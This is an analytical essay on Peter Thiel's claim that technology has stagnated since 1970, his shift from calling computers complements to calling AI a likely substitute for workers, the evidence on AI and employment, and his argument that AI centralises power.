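# Peter Thiel's doubts that AI will end technological stagnation

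## What Thiel means by stagnation

Peter Thiel is a German-born American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was Facebook's first outside investor. He also writes and lectures on politics and history, and has a considerable following on the American right. Since about 2011 he has argued that technological progress slowed sharply around 1970 in nearly every field except computing. This is his stagnation thesis, and he judges artificial intelligence against it. Others share this view, and according to The Scholar's Stage's *Has Technological Progress Stalled*, it is in many ways the starting point of "progress studies", a loose movement of people who want to know why innovation speeds up or slows down.

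Thiel made the case at length in "The End of the Future", an essay published in the conservative magazine National Review on 3 October 2011. He measured progress against the hopes of the 1950s and 1960s, which he admitted were lofty, and found that it had fallen short in many fields. The Stanford Review, the student newspaper Thiel had founded, published a response titled *Is it the End of the Future?*

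In June 2025 Thiel restated the thesis to Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, as a claim about speed. He said that change accelerated from about 1750 to 1970, as ships, then trains, cars and planes kept getting faster, up to the supersonic Concorde and the Apollo moon landings. After that, he said, progress slowed in most fields but did not stop. Refuting him therefore takes evidence that the overall pace did not slow, and a new medicine or a better battery is not enough.

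### Bits and atoms

Thiel calls the exception to stagnation "bits", meaning computing and information technology, and the rest "atoms", meaning energy, transport, medicine, building and the physical world generally. In a 2025 Spectator interview, *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’*, he listed computers, the internet, mobile phones and cryptocurrency as the fields that kept moving, and added AI with a "maybe". He thinks the change shows in how people use the word "technology". He told The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, in 2026 that in 1967 the word would have meant computers but also rockets, supersonic aviation, new medicines and the Green Revolution in farming, while now it usually means computers.

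His venture capital firm, Founders Fund, put the complaint into a slogan: "We wanted flying cars; instead we got 140 characters." The slogan was aimed at Twitter, which then limited posts to that length. Thiel told MIT Technology Review that he did not object to Twitter as a business, but that one company's success can be a symptom of general failure. He named cures for cancer or Alzheimer's disease as examples of advances that would matter more.

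Travel is Thiel's most literal example of stagnation. Top speeds rose for centuries, then fell when airlines retired Concorde in 2003, and airport security has since made trips longer. The example is vivid but a rather weak measure of stagnation, because only fourteen Concordes ever flew for airlines and their retirement slowed very few people down.

Richard Ngo and Jeremy Nixon reprint long extracts from the essay in their anthology of Thiel's statements on progress. Its other examples are stronger. Grain yields rose 126 per cent between 1950 and 1980, or about 2.8 per cent a year, but only 47 per cent over the next three decades, or about 1.3 per cent a year. American men gained 4.7 years of life expectancy between 1970 and 1990 and 3.8 years over the next two decades. Congress promised in 1970 to defeat cancer within six years. Thiel doubted that any politician could now persuade the public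 to support a comparable war on Alzheimer's, although nearly a third of 85-year-old Americans have some form of dementia. He was still using dementia research as an example with Douthat in 2025. Progress since the essay weakens his complaint only slightly. Two antibody drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slow the decline, but neither is a cure.

He contrasts NASA's drift over recent decades with the moon programme, which took less than ten years from Kennedy's announcement to the landing. He grants that Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX and carmaker Tesla are real achievements outside information technology, and thinks people prize them so highly because such achievements are rare.

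The essay's claims about energy have held up worst. Thiel wrote in 2011 that nuclear power had long since lost its promise, that "clean tech" had come to mean energy nobody could afford, and that the likely alternative to expensive oil was dirty coal. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. American coal-fired generation more than halved over the same period. One case of fast progress in physical technology does not refute a claim about most fields, but this case is large and in a sector he had singled out.

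### Why he thinks it happened

Thiel is more cautious about the causes of the slowdown than about the slowdown itself, and tends to begin by saying that there are too many of them. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, he listed government sclerosis and over-regulation, the decay of education, and the possibility that discovery has become harder in some fields, as when physicists build a new collider and find few new particles. He settled on a different explanation, that science had come to look like a trap. Around 1970, he said, a quarter of a century after Hiroshima, people realised that they could blow up the world many times over and began to wonder what the point of going faster was. He told The Spectator much the same in December 2025, naming risk aversion and regulation and then calling the fear of dangerous science the "deeper cause".

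In the 2026 Salient interview, Thiel gives two kinds of explanation for stagnation. The "nature" explanation is that scientists made the easy discoveries and ran out of ideas. The "nurture" explanation is that the culture changed, with people becoming averse to risk and science becoming "feminized, bureaucratic, and regulated". He stresses nurture and calls it the more optimistic explanation, presumably because a culture can change back. He attributes this change to fear. Much of science is "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge serves civilian and military ends, and after the atomic bomb nobody could ignore that.

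Thiel sees this caution in how research funding changed. In the 1950s and 1960s, he says, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, amounted to one person who knew twenty great people and gave them money. In the 1970s, formal applications and peer review replaced that arrangement because it looked arbitrary. He thinks the new process weeds out eccentrics, even though it sounds more rigorous, and that the eccentric professor is going extinct.

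Parts of this argument have little support. To explain why the slowdown came twenty-five years after the bomb, Thiel suggests, without offering evidence, that cultural change begins in childhood and that a generation raised on Dr. Seuss instead of Tintin had less appetite for the moon. His history of nuclear power is better supported but contains errors. India tested a bomb in 1974 after receiving reactor technology from Canada and the United States, and Thiel believes that the real mandate of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American licensing body, has been to stop the spread of weapons, with reactor safety as the official justification. He adds that the commission has approved basically no reactor designs in almost fifty years. In fact, it has certified several since 1997, including the AP1000, and two AP1000 reactors now run at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Utilities have seldom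 built the certified designs, which fits an explanation based on cost and delay better than one based on a covert ban.

Thiel gave the Salient two reasons for blaming stagnation on nurture rather than the difficulty of the problems. The first is that scientists who have failed have an interest in saying the problems were too hard, which justifies only suspicion. The second is that, as an investor in reactors and biotechnology, he has seen a decent number of good ideas that could not get past regulators. This is evidence, but from a skewed sample, because a venture capitalist hears mostly from founders who believe in their product and resent any obstacle to it.

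### How anyone could tell

The essay opens with the difficulty of comparing progress across fields, which Thiel has never claimed to solve. Each field now takes half a lifetime to master, so it is hard for anyone to compare progress in nanotechnology with progress in cryptography or string theory. The passage, reproduced in the Growth Matters blog post *Peter Thiel* (2011), also suggests that scientists may behave like politicians when they describe their own fields. People can check such claims only in a field they have mastered. Thiel gave the Hoover Institution a more everyday example, asking how to weigh the smoothness of an iPhone against the lack of a flying car.

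Thiel gets around this by ignoring what specialists report and looking for effects that anyone can see. He told Douthat that he would use three tests: whether people live better than their parents did at the same age, how many breakthroughs there are, and what society gets back for its spending on research. He set a looser standard in the Salient, saying that people may measure progress however they like, by plane speeds, cancer cures or income per head, as long as they measure something. But people who can choose the indicator can usually find one that supports their view, whether they believe in stagnation or rapid progress.

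The comparison with parents is the easiest of the three to make. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues made it in *The Fading American Dream* (2017). About 90 per cent of Americans born in 1940 earned more at thirty than their parents had at that age, after inflation. Among those born in the 1980s, about half did, so Thiel is right about the result. Chetty's team also investigated the cause by recalculating the younger group's figure under different assumptions. If the economy had grown as fast as it did in the earlier period, 62 per cent would have out-earned their parents. If growth had stayed at its actual rate but been shared as evenly as it was for the older group, 80 per cent would have. Most of the decline therefore came from changes in how the gains were shared, which makes this comparison a poor measure of invention.

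Thiel's own figures on pay have a similar weakness. He calls the stagnation of American wages since 1973 the most important economic development of recent times. By the essay's numbers, median incomes rose only 10 per cent over the next 38 years, while mean incomes rose 29 per cent, or 0.7 per cent a year. Benefits such as health insurance added another 0.2 points a year. He notes that the whole gain would vanish if the government had understated inflation by 0.9 points a year. His arithmetic is right, but most economists think the government overstated inflation. The Boskin Commission, which reported to the US Senate in 1996, concluded that the official index overstated it by about 1.1 points a year. Officials have since corrected part of the problem. A correction of that size over the whole period would put growth at about 2 per cent a year rather than zero.

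He has also exaggerated the growth that came before the stagnation. In a 2012 debate with Eric Schmidt of Google, he said that wages rose sixfold between 1932 and 1972. Wages would have had to grow about 4.6 per cent a year for forty years, far faster than anything in the productivity record.

Output per hour is the best single check on Thiel's thesis, because it measures what workers produce regardless of how the proceeds are divided. In US Bureau of Labor Statistics data for businesses outside farming, it grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the first rate and in 47 years at the second. Growth recovered to roughly 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, as companies made and installed computers and networks, then fell to about 1.4 per cent a year over the next fifteen years.

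Productivity growth slowed when Thiel says it did, and in half a century of computing it has recovered only once, for about nine years. But slower productivity growth does not have to mean slower invention, as one of Thiel's own arguments shows. In a 2019 conversation with the investor Eric Weinstein, which Ngo and Nixon also excerpt, he pointed out that gains of 5 per cent a year in manufacturing add three points to overall growth when manufacturing is 60 per cent of the economy, but only one point when it is 20 per cent. Inventors in that example do as well as ever, but overall growth falls because the economy has moved towards nursing, teaching and waiting at tables, which are hard to automate.

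### Returns to research

Nobody has managed to count breakthroughs, because there is no agreed unit, and Thiel has not proposed one. He does have a calculation for the returns to research. The writer Dan Wang recorded an early version in *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?*, based on there being 100 times as many scientists as in 1920. In the Salient interview, Thiel instead uses the number of new PhDs, which is also about 100 times what it was in the 1920s. He says that if science still advances as fast as it did in that decade, which he associates with quantum mechanics and penicillin, the average scientist achieves 99 per cent less than one did then.

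This is a rough estimate, but more careful work has produced a surprisingly similar figure. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as the growth rate of an economy's efficiency divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. In the United States, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or nearly 98 per cent, halving about every thirteen years.

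The size of the fall depends partly on that definition. Growth of 2 per cent adds much more to a large economy than to a small one, so a measure of absolute gains would show a gentler decline. But Bloom and colleagues also looked inside particular industries, and their best-known case, Moore's law, is awkward for Thiel. Keeping up this regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

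Chips underlie the bits economy, the one area where Thiel sees steady progress. No agency has to approve a new processor the way the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug, and horror at Hiroshima did not shut down chip research. If each researcher's contribution shrank even there, then regulation and fear cannot be the general explanation, and the "nature" account that Thiel resists looks stronger than he allows. Nurture may still explain why nuclear power did so much worse than chips. Computing kept advancing because research effort increased enormously, and other fields either did not receive such an increase or could not use it.

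### Whether he undercounts the digital economy

The main objection is that Thiel misplaces the line between bits and atoms. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation*, a response on a University of Washington faculty page to the Douthat interview, describes the internet and AI as general-purpose technologies that reshape physical industries from within, including logistics, farming and drug discovery. It also faults him for expecting progress to arrive as single, spectacular machines. Most inventions recombine older ones. The smartphone joined the telephone to the microprocessor, satellite positioning and the internet, and small steps like this can together transform a whole economy. The response locates stagnation in institutions instead, accepting that the United States struggles to build high-speed rail and new nuclear plants.

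That concession brings the two sides closer than the title suggests, since Thiel also blames institutions. They still disagree about how much the digital advances are worth, and the rejoinder's examples come without estimates of their size. Thiel replied, in a 2014 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, that change and progress are different things. He said email transformed how people communicate but takes up so much time that it made them only moderately more productive.

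Even if the statistics leave out the value of free services, that omission would probably explain only part of the slowdown after 2004. In 2017, the economist Chad Syverson compared the output lost in the slowdown with published estimates of what the internet is worth to its users. The largest estimate equaled only about a third of the lost output.

A better defence of computers is that their gains may take decades to arrive. The economist Paul David showed in 1990 that electric power took about forty years to raise productivity in American factories, because owners first had to rebuild them around the new motors. A long wait is therefore weak evidence against computers, and the productivity surge of 1995 to 2004 may have been only the first of the gains. But the microprocessor dates from 1971, so computers have already had more time than electric motors needed.

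## Do computers help workers or replace them?

In 2014 Thiel dismissed the fear that computers would put people out of work. His complaint about computers was that so little else was advancing. In "Man and Machine", the twelfth chapter of *Zero to One*, the book on startups he published that year with Blake Masters, he argued that computers are complements to human workers rather than substitutes for them. In economics, a complement raises the value of human work and so the demand for it, while a substitute does the work in a person's place and so lowers the demand for that person's labour. By the end of 2025 Thiel thought that AI was probably more of a substitute.

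### The argument of "Man and Machine"

Around the turn of the century, American workers feared that globalisation would make them compete with cheaper Mexican labour. Thiel thinks this fear was reasonable, because people can do each other's jobs, but he argues that Americans then wrongly applied it to computers.

His main reason is that people and computers are good at different things. People can make plans and decide what to do in complicated situations, but they cope badly with enormous amounts of data. Computers process data efficiently but do poorly at judgments that anyone would find simple. His example is a 2012 Google system that used 16,000 processors to scan 10 million YouTube thumbnails and learned to identify a cat with 75 per cent accuracy, whereas an average four-year-old can identify one flawlessly. Thiel concluded that because people and computers are "categorically different",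 people gain far more from working with computers than from trading with each other.

Thiel's example was soon out of date. In February 2015, five months after the book came out, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an image classifier with an error rate of 4.94 per cent on a standard test, against an estimated 5.1 per cent for a person. Thiel's comparison between the child and the computer described 2012, and he gave no reason to think the child's lead would last.

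He also argues that computers do not compete with people as consumers. When millions of Chinese workers grow richer, they buy petrol and pork, and Americans pay more for both, whereas computers need only "a nominal amount of electricity". This was a reasonable argument in 2014, but Thiel has since weakened it. He told The Spectator in December 2025 that AI could be quite inflationary, because data centres need a lot of power and regulation makes it hard to supply more. He also said that demand for capital could push up interest rates. A household that pays more for electricity or a mortgage as a result is competing with computers for resources.

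Thiel concludes from these two premises that the most valuable companies of the coming decades will use computers to help people solve hard problems instead of asking what computers can do alone. His main example is PayPal, which in mid-2000 was losing more than $10 million a month to credit card fraud and handling too many payments for people to check each one. Max Levchin, a co-founder, and a team of mathematicians first wrote software that cancelled bogus payments automatically, but thieves caught on within an hour or two and changed their methods. The engineers then rewrote the software to flag suspicious payments for human analysts, who made the final decision.

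PayPal called the system Igor, after a Russian fraudster who had boasted that the company would never stop him. Thiel credits it with PayPal's first quarterly profit, in early 2002. He probably gives it too much credit, since a company growing that fast had other reasons for its finances to improve. But the case shows that automation failed at first because the software of the time could not adapt when the fraudsters changed their methods.

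Thiel took the same design to Palantir, which he founded in 2004 with Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen and others. Its software searches government data such as phone records and bank accounts, and flags suspicious activity for a trained analyst to review. The book lists many successes, including predicting where insurgents would plant bombs in Afghanistan and prosecuting insider traders, but never compares them with what analysts achieved without the software. It also says Palantir was on track to book $1 billion of sales in 2014. That figure presumably counted signed contracts, because annual revenue did not reach $1 billion until 2020.

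The chapter's argument about the professions is stronger because it doesn't depend on computers staying bad at tasks such as recognising cats. A lawyer has to explain the same solution differently to a client, an opposing counsel and a judge, and a recruiter has to investigate candidates and win them over. Thiel grants that computers might do some of these tasks but says they cannot combine them effectively. By his count, more than 97 per cent of recruiters were using LinkedIn, which had changed how they searched for candidates but had not replaced the recruiters themselves. A job can therefore survive the automation of several of its parts.

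### Strong AI and the four futures

Thiel's one exception was "strong AI", by which he means computers that surpass people on every important dimension and could replace them. He compares it to a lottery ticket that brings either utopia or extinction, but he called replacement "a worry for the 22nd century". At a conference held by The Economist, he said that intelligent robots threatening middle-class jobs was like science fiction and "might happen in 100 years, maybe never", CNN Money reported in February 2015.

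This sets the bar for replacement much too high. An employer can replace a worker with a computer that does the job well enough and cheaply enough, even if it doesn't surpass people at everything.

In the book's conclusion, "Stagnation or Singularity?", Thiel considers four possibilities for the distant future, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, a plateau at roughly the living standards of today's rich countries, extinction, and an accelerating takeoff. He thinks the cycle is unlikely, because knowledge is now so widespread that anything able to destroy civilisation would probably kill everyone. He does not expect the plateau to last, because without new technology countries would fight over scarce resources, and a global war could end in extinction. That leaves extinction or takeoff, which he shortens to "nothing or something".

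The most dramatic kind of takeoff is the Singularity, technological change so powerful that nobody can foresee what follows. The inventor Ray Kurzweil considers it inevitable, but Thiel disagrees and insists that people have to build a better future themselves. He rules out the plateau rather quickly, without considering whether a shrinking population might ease the pressure on resources. But his belief that standing still is dangerous later gave him a reason to support AI even if it replaced workers.

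### When a complement becomes a substitute

The same tool can change from complementing workers to replacing them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a payments company can hire fraud analysts for $400 a day, and each can check 100 payments a day. One payment in 100 is fraudulent, and stopping it saves $300. An analyst who checks payments at random saves an average of $300 a day, less than the job costs, so the company hires nobody. Then it buys software that flags 1,000 suspicious payments a day, of which one in five is fraudulent. Each analyst would now stop an average of 20 frauds a day and save $6,000, so the company hires ten to check everything the software flags. At this stage the software complements the analysts, because it makes them worth hiring.

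A later version settles 900 of the 1,000 flagged payments by itself, as accurately as the analysts did. The remaining 100 are enough work for one person. Each analyst's settled cases have risen tenfold, from 100 a day to 1,000, but 90% fewer analysts are needed.

If F is the number of flagged payments a day and s is the share the software settles alone, the company needs F × (1 − s) / 100 analysts. When s is 0.9, it keeps all ten analysts only if F grows tenfold, perhaps because cheaper fraud checks bring in more customers. When s is 0.99, F has to grow a hundredfold, and when s reaches 1, the company needs no analysts however much F grows. The software stops complementing the analysts once the share of cases left to people shrinks faster than the number of cases grows.

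J. Bradford DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, objected to Thiel's view in *Will robots make our lives better or worse?* (2014), an article for the World Economic Forum. He argued that the workers who remain after automation may not be paid more, because pay depends on what they could earn elsewhere and not on how much they produce with their machines. Manchester in the 1840s had the highest labour productivity the world had ever seen, but its factory workers' wages depended on what they could have earned by going back to the potato fields of Ireland. DeLong thought Thiel might still turn out to be right if jobs outside the automated part of the economy stayed valuable, but he did not think it was safe to count on that.

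### How Thiel changed his mind

Thiel was less sure of himself by 21 February 2024, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him for *Political Theology* (2024), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler. Cowen asked whether AI would cost writers and pundits their influence. Thiel expected the opposite, saying that AI looked "much worse for the math people than the word people". People had told him that AI models would solve all the problems in the US Math Olympiad within three to five years. He recalled that as a good young chess player he had wanted society to test everyone on chess, until computers undermined the idea in 1997. He thought they would undermine the use of mathematics as a test in the same way.

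Thiel was talking about prestige as much as jobs. Medical schools use physics and calculus to weed out applicants, and he doubted that either had much to do with being a good neurosurgeon.

The forecast about mathematics was, if anything, too cautious. Seventeen months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a harder competition. His claim about words is less well supported. Customer service consists almost entirely of talking and writing, and a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, uses it as an example of an occupation where employment has fallen for young workers but held steady or grown for older ones.

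At the same event, an audience member asked whether technology would leave more people unable to contribute to the economy. Thiel answered that the Luddites, who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, had "been wrong for a long time", but that AI scared him somewhat. He said it was perhaps "less complementary, more a game of substitution". Even if it was, he said, he would favour AI because he expected things to go badly without it.

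Thiel went further in an interview with The Spectator in December 2025. He said AI might complement human labour, but was "probably more of a substitute than a complement", and that to many people it would have a "zero sum feel". He still thought the United States should accept AI because the country had no other source of growth. He does not explain in the published interview what changed his mind.

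Thiel's reasoning may not have changed much. In 2014 he accepted that foreign workers could replace Americans because their abilities overlapped, but he thought computers could not because their abilities did not overlap with people's. Once AI can do much of what people do, the same reasoning implies that it could replace workers too.

Thiel also told the magazine that he had been "allergic" to the term AI because it was a buzzword whose meaning kept shifting. He recalled a 2016 government report that would have read the same with "computers" in place of "AI". Bostrom used the term in 2014 for machines far smarter than people. The investor Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018, though Thiel dates it to 2017) used it for fairly simple machine learning on large amounts of data. In 2022 it came to mean large language models, which can pass the Turing test by conversing well enough that people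 mistake them for humans. Thiel said researchers had thought of AI in roughly those terms for 70 years but had forgotten about it in the decade before it arrived.

The complaint is fair, but his own book has the same confusion. Its chapter "Man and Machine" describes machine learning as a way of finding patterns in data and strong AI as science fiction. The chapter's argument doesn't account for anything in between, which is where language models turned out to be, since they handle many kinds of work without surpassing people at all of them.

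### Employment in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (revised 2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses data through June 2026 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. According to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026), the sample held between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, and total employment in it grew by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The study compares occupations more and less exposed to AI within each age group.

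Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job loss. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young workers, rather than from young workers losing their jobs. The gap had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

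The same data offer some support for both of Thiel's positions. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks instead of workers. In occupations where they use it mainly to help workers, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff.

Whether AI caused the gap is less clear. The gap persists when the researchers leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they control for education. Part of the gap predates generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early, descriptive indicators rather than causal estimates.

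Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found less cause for concern in a government household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work, did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

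These results are compatible. When a graduate can't get a programming job and goes into nursing instead, employment falls in an exposed occupation but unemployment doesn't rise. If that is what is happening, AI is closing off some careers, but the people who would have entered them are finding other work. That would be a milder form of substitution than Thiel's critics feared, though it would still cause some hardship.

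Researchers disagree more sharply about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted hiring rather than base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the asset manager Apollo, found the reverse. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Anthropic's AI models. In the most exposed occupations, they found a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023 but no detectable effect on employment. They think firms are keeping the productivity gains, which is close to what DeLong warned of. But the two studies measure exposure differently and cover different periods, so neither settles how employers are responding.

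### The length of task that AI can complete

Employment data lag behind what the technology can do, because companies take time to reorganise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability more directly. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length was about an hour in March 2025. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it doubled every four months in METR's original chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the chart with tasks that take people far longer, and found some abilities still improving exponentially. Even an hour of skilled work done without help is hard to reconcile with Thiel's picture of a tool that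 only processes data for someone else to judge.

The exact lengths are uncertain because it is hard to estimate how long a task takes a person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured length of 10 hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

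Each doubling also doesn't represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the recent progress has been in the harder range, so the trend doesn't come only from easy early gains.

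People still do better than AI models at work that requires judgment and can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics because a computer can mark the results, but they have no similar way to mark the choice of a research direction.

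### What is left of the 2014 argument

The idea that people and computers have fixed differences in ability has failed. Thiel wrote that computers could not interpret complex behaviour or compare patterns from different sources, and that useful insight had to come from a human analyst. Language models now do much of this work. People are still better at some kinds of judgment, but they were once better at recognising cats too, so it would be unwise to base another theory on their current advantage.

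His point about the professions may hold even if people and computers are not opposites, as long as software does some part of the job worse than people do, or at greater cost, and there is enough demand for that part. If a model succeeds at only half its tasks, for example, someone still has to check which ones it got right. Thiel's business advice has also worked for Palantir, which investors valued at more than $400 billion in late 2025, though a high share price does not show that its software has increased the demand for analysts.

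Even if this version of the argument is right, some workers are much safer than others. Beginners tend to get the routine cases, which are the first to be automated, while senior workers handle the difficult ones. The same program can therefore replace a junior analyst and make a senior one more valuable, which fits the age pattern in the payroll data. But senior analysts learn the job by doing junior work, so a company that stops hiring beginners will eventually run short of the experienced people its software is supposed to help.

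## Why he called AI communist, and what he fears now

Thiel's best-known remark about AI concerns power rather than jobs. He made it on 31 January 2018 at the Hoover Institution, in a discussion of technology and politics with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman that the historian Niall Ferguson moderated. "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing," Thiel said, as the technology site CTOvision recorded it. He then put it more ideologically: "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist". Crypto here means currencies such as Bitcoin, which people can send to each other without a bank.

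Ferguson asked what anyone could do about authoritarian governments that use technology to restrict freedom. According to Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics*, Hoffman answered that such governments had learned to "game" the internet. He was still "optimistic, but not utopian" that creative people would find ways to use information for freedom. His answer shows that he thought either side could win with the same tools, whereas Thiel thought some tools favoured one side.

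### What the slogan means

At Stanford, Thiel said that with enough data, an official in Moscow could set the price of potatoes in Leningrad. He was alluding to an old argument against socialism. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1945 that no central office could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and only market prices bring it together. If computers could collect that knowledge, central planning might work.

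Thiel had largely given up the economic half of this claim by November 2019, when he lectured at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York. The blog Boing Boing published long extracts from the lecture. When an audience member asked him to explain the slogan, he said AI could make communism work "at least as a political theory", though perhaps not as an economic one. He said a government with enough data could know more about people than they know about themselves, and compared this to the all-seeing eye of Sauron in *The Lord of the Rings*. The political claim is easier to defend because secret police only need facts such as whom people met, while a planner has to find out what people would give up to get something, which they mostly show by buying it.

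He had put the slogan in a longer history a few weeks earlier, in a talk at COSM, a technology conference near Seattle, which Mind Matters transcribed in *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel*. In 1969, he said, people expected a few giant computers to run everything. In 1999 they expected the internet to break up power. By 2019 they expected Google, and governments resembling Google, to control the world's information, and Thiel bet that the trend would reverse. This history gives reason to doubt the slogan, because if informed people misjudged the politics of computing in 1969 and again in 1999, Thiel could have misjudged the politics of AI in 2018.

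He qualified the claim in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, in an interview with the conservative radio host Hugh Hewitt. According to Hewitt's transcript, *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines* (2023), Thiel said technology is in some ways neutral and depends on how people use it, but can still lean one way politically. AI favours whoever holds the most data, computing power or authority, which makes it a centralising technology.

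This claim is about power, not directly about growth. A government could use AI to watch everyone whether the economy was booming or stagnant. Thiel came closest to connecting the two at COSM, where he said that Silicon Valley had consolidated into larger companies, which made it harder for small ones, which are better at doing new things, to break through.

### Data, computing power and surveillance

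The AI of 2018 suited Thiel's argument because most of it was still pattern-finding software, and the company or government with the most records usually got the best results. Language models are different because they learn largely from public text, which a new company can gather without knowing anything about people's private lives. Thiel told Hewitt that ChatGPT was the first threat to Google's search monopoly in twenty years. Google had far more data about people than OpenAI did, but it didn't help. Still, Thiel named Microsoft, another very large company, as the one gaining from ChatGPT.

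Computing power has become the bigger obstacle. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise about eightyfold in five years, so few organisations can afford to keep competing.

Using a finished model is much easier than training one. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable servers can run it. Sebastian Raschka reported in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that it ranked first among downloadable models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The highest-ranked model that people can run without its maker's permission therefore comes from a country Thiel uses as his example of centralised AI. Its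 users still depend on Moonshot, or an equally rich company, to train the next one.

His premise about surveillance has become stronger. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 90,000 people full-time in a country of 16 million, partly because people had to read letters and listen to calls. Language models can do much of that reading. Earlier kinds of AI already helped governments control people. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including for commercial customers. Repression and innovation grew together in this case, so evidence that AI centralises power does not show that it will prolong stagnation.

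### China and crypto

Thiel's shortest argument is that the Chinese Communist Party loves AI and hates crypto. The first claim fits Beijing's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, although the party is warier of chatbots. Since 2023 its rules have required chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", because a chatbot that answers any question could undermine censorship.

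The second half was less obvious when he said it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that about three-quarters of Bitcoin mining, the computing that secures the currency and earns new coins, took place in China in September 2019. In April 2021 Thiel wondered whether Bitcoin was partly a Chinese financial weapon against the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the slogan. The Chinese government proved him right about its attitude when it outlawed cryptocurrency transactions in September 2021.

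Crypto is also less decentralised than Thiel's contrast with AI requires. In 2014 a single group of miners, GHash.io, briefly supplied more than half of Bitcoin's computing power, enough to reverse recent payments. Although the software lets people do without a bank, many owners leave their coins with an exchange for convenience, much as they would leave money in a bank. When the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing.

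### Who collects the returns

In December 2025 Thiel worried about the concentration of economic gains rather than state power. He told The Spectator that AI seemed very concentrated in bigger companies, so a few of them might capture much of the returns and growth might be very uneven.

*Peter Thiel lehnt jede KI-Pause ab* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Thiel saw no monopoly among AI providers. Both statements could be true, since four or five companies can share most of an industry's profits. But if they compete hard and customers can switch to models like Kimi, prices should fall and customers should get more of the gains. The worry is plausible, but it depends on how long the competition lasts.

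Thiel is in an odd position to complain, because his book *Zero to One* advises founders to build monopolies. He told The Spectator that big tech was "maybe too powerful, too strong", but that from an insider's perspective it was the kind of business one wants to build.

### The one-world state

Since 2025 Thiel has talked less about how governments might use AI and more about how they might stop it. He told Ross Douthat that June that people's default answer to dangerous technology is world government. For AI, he said, this would mean an authority that controlled all computers and logged every keystroke to make sure nobody programmed a dangerous AI. He wondered whether that would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

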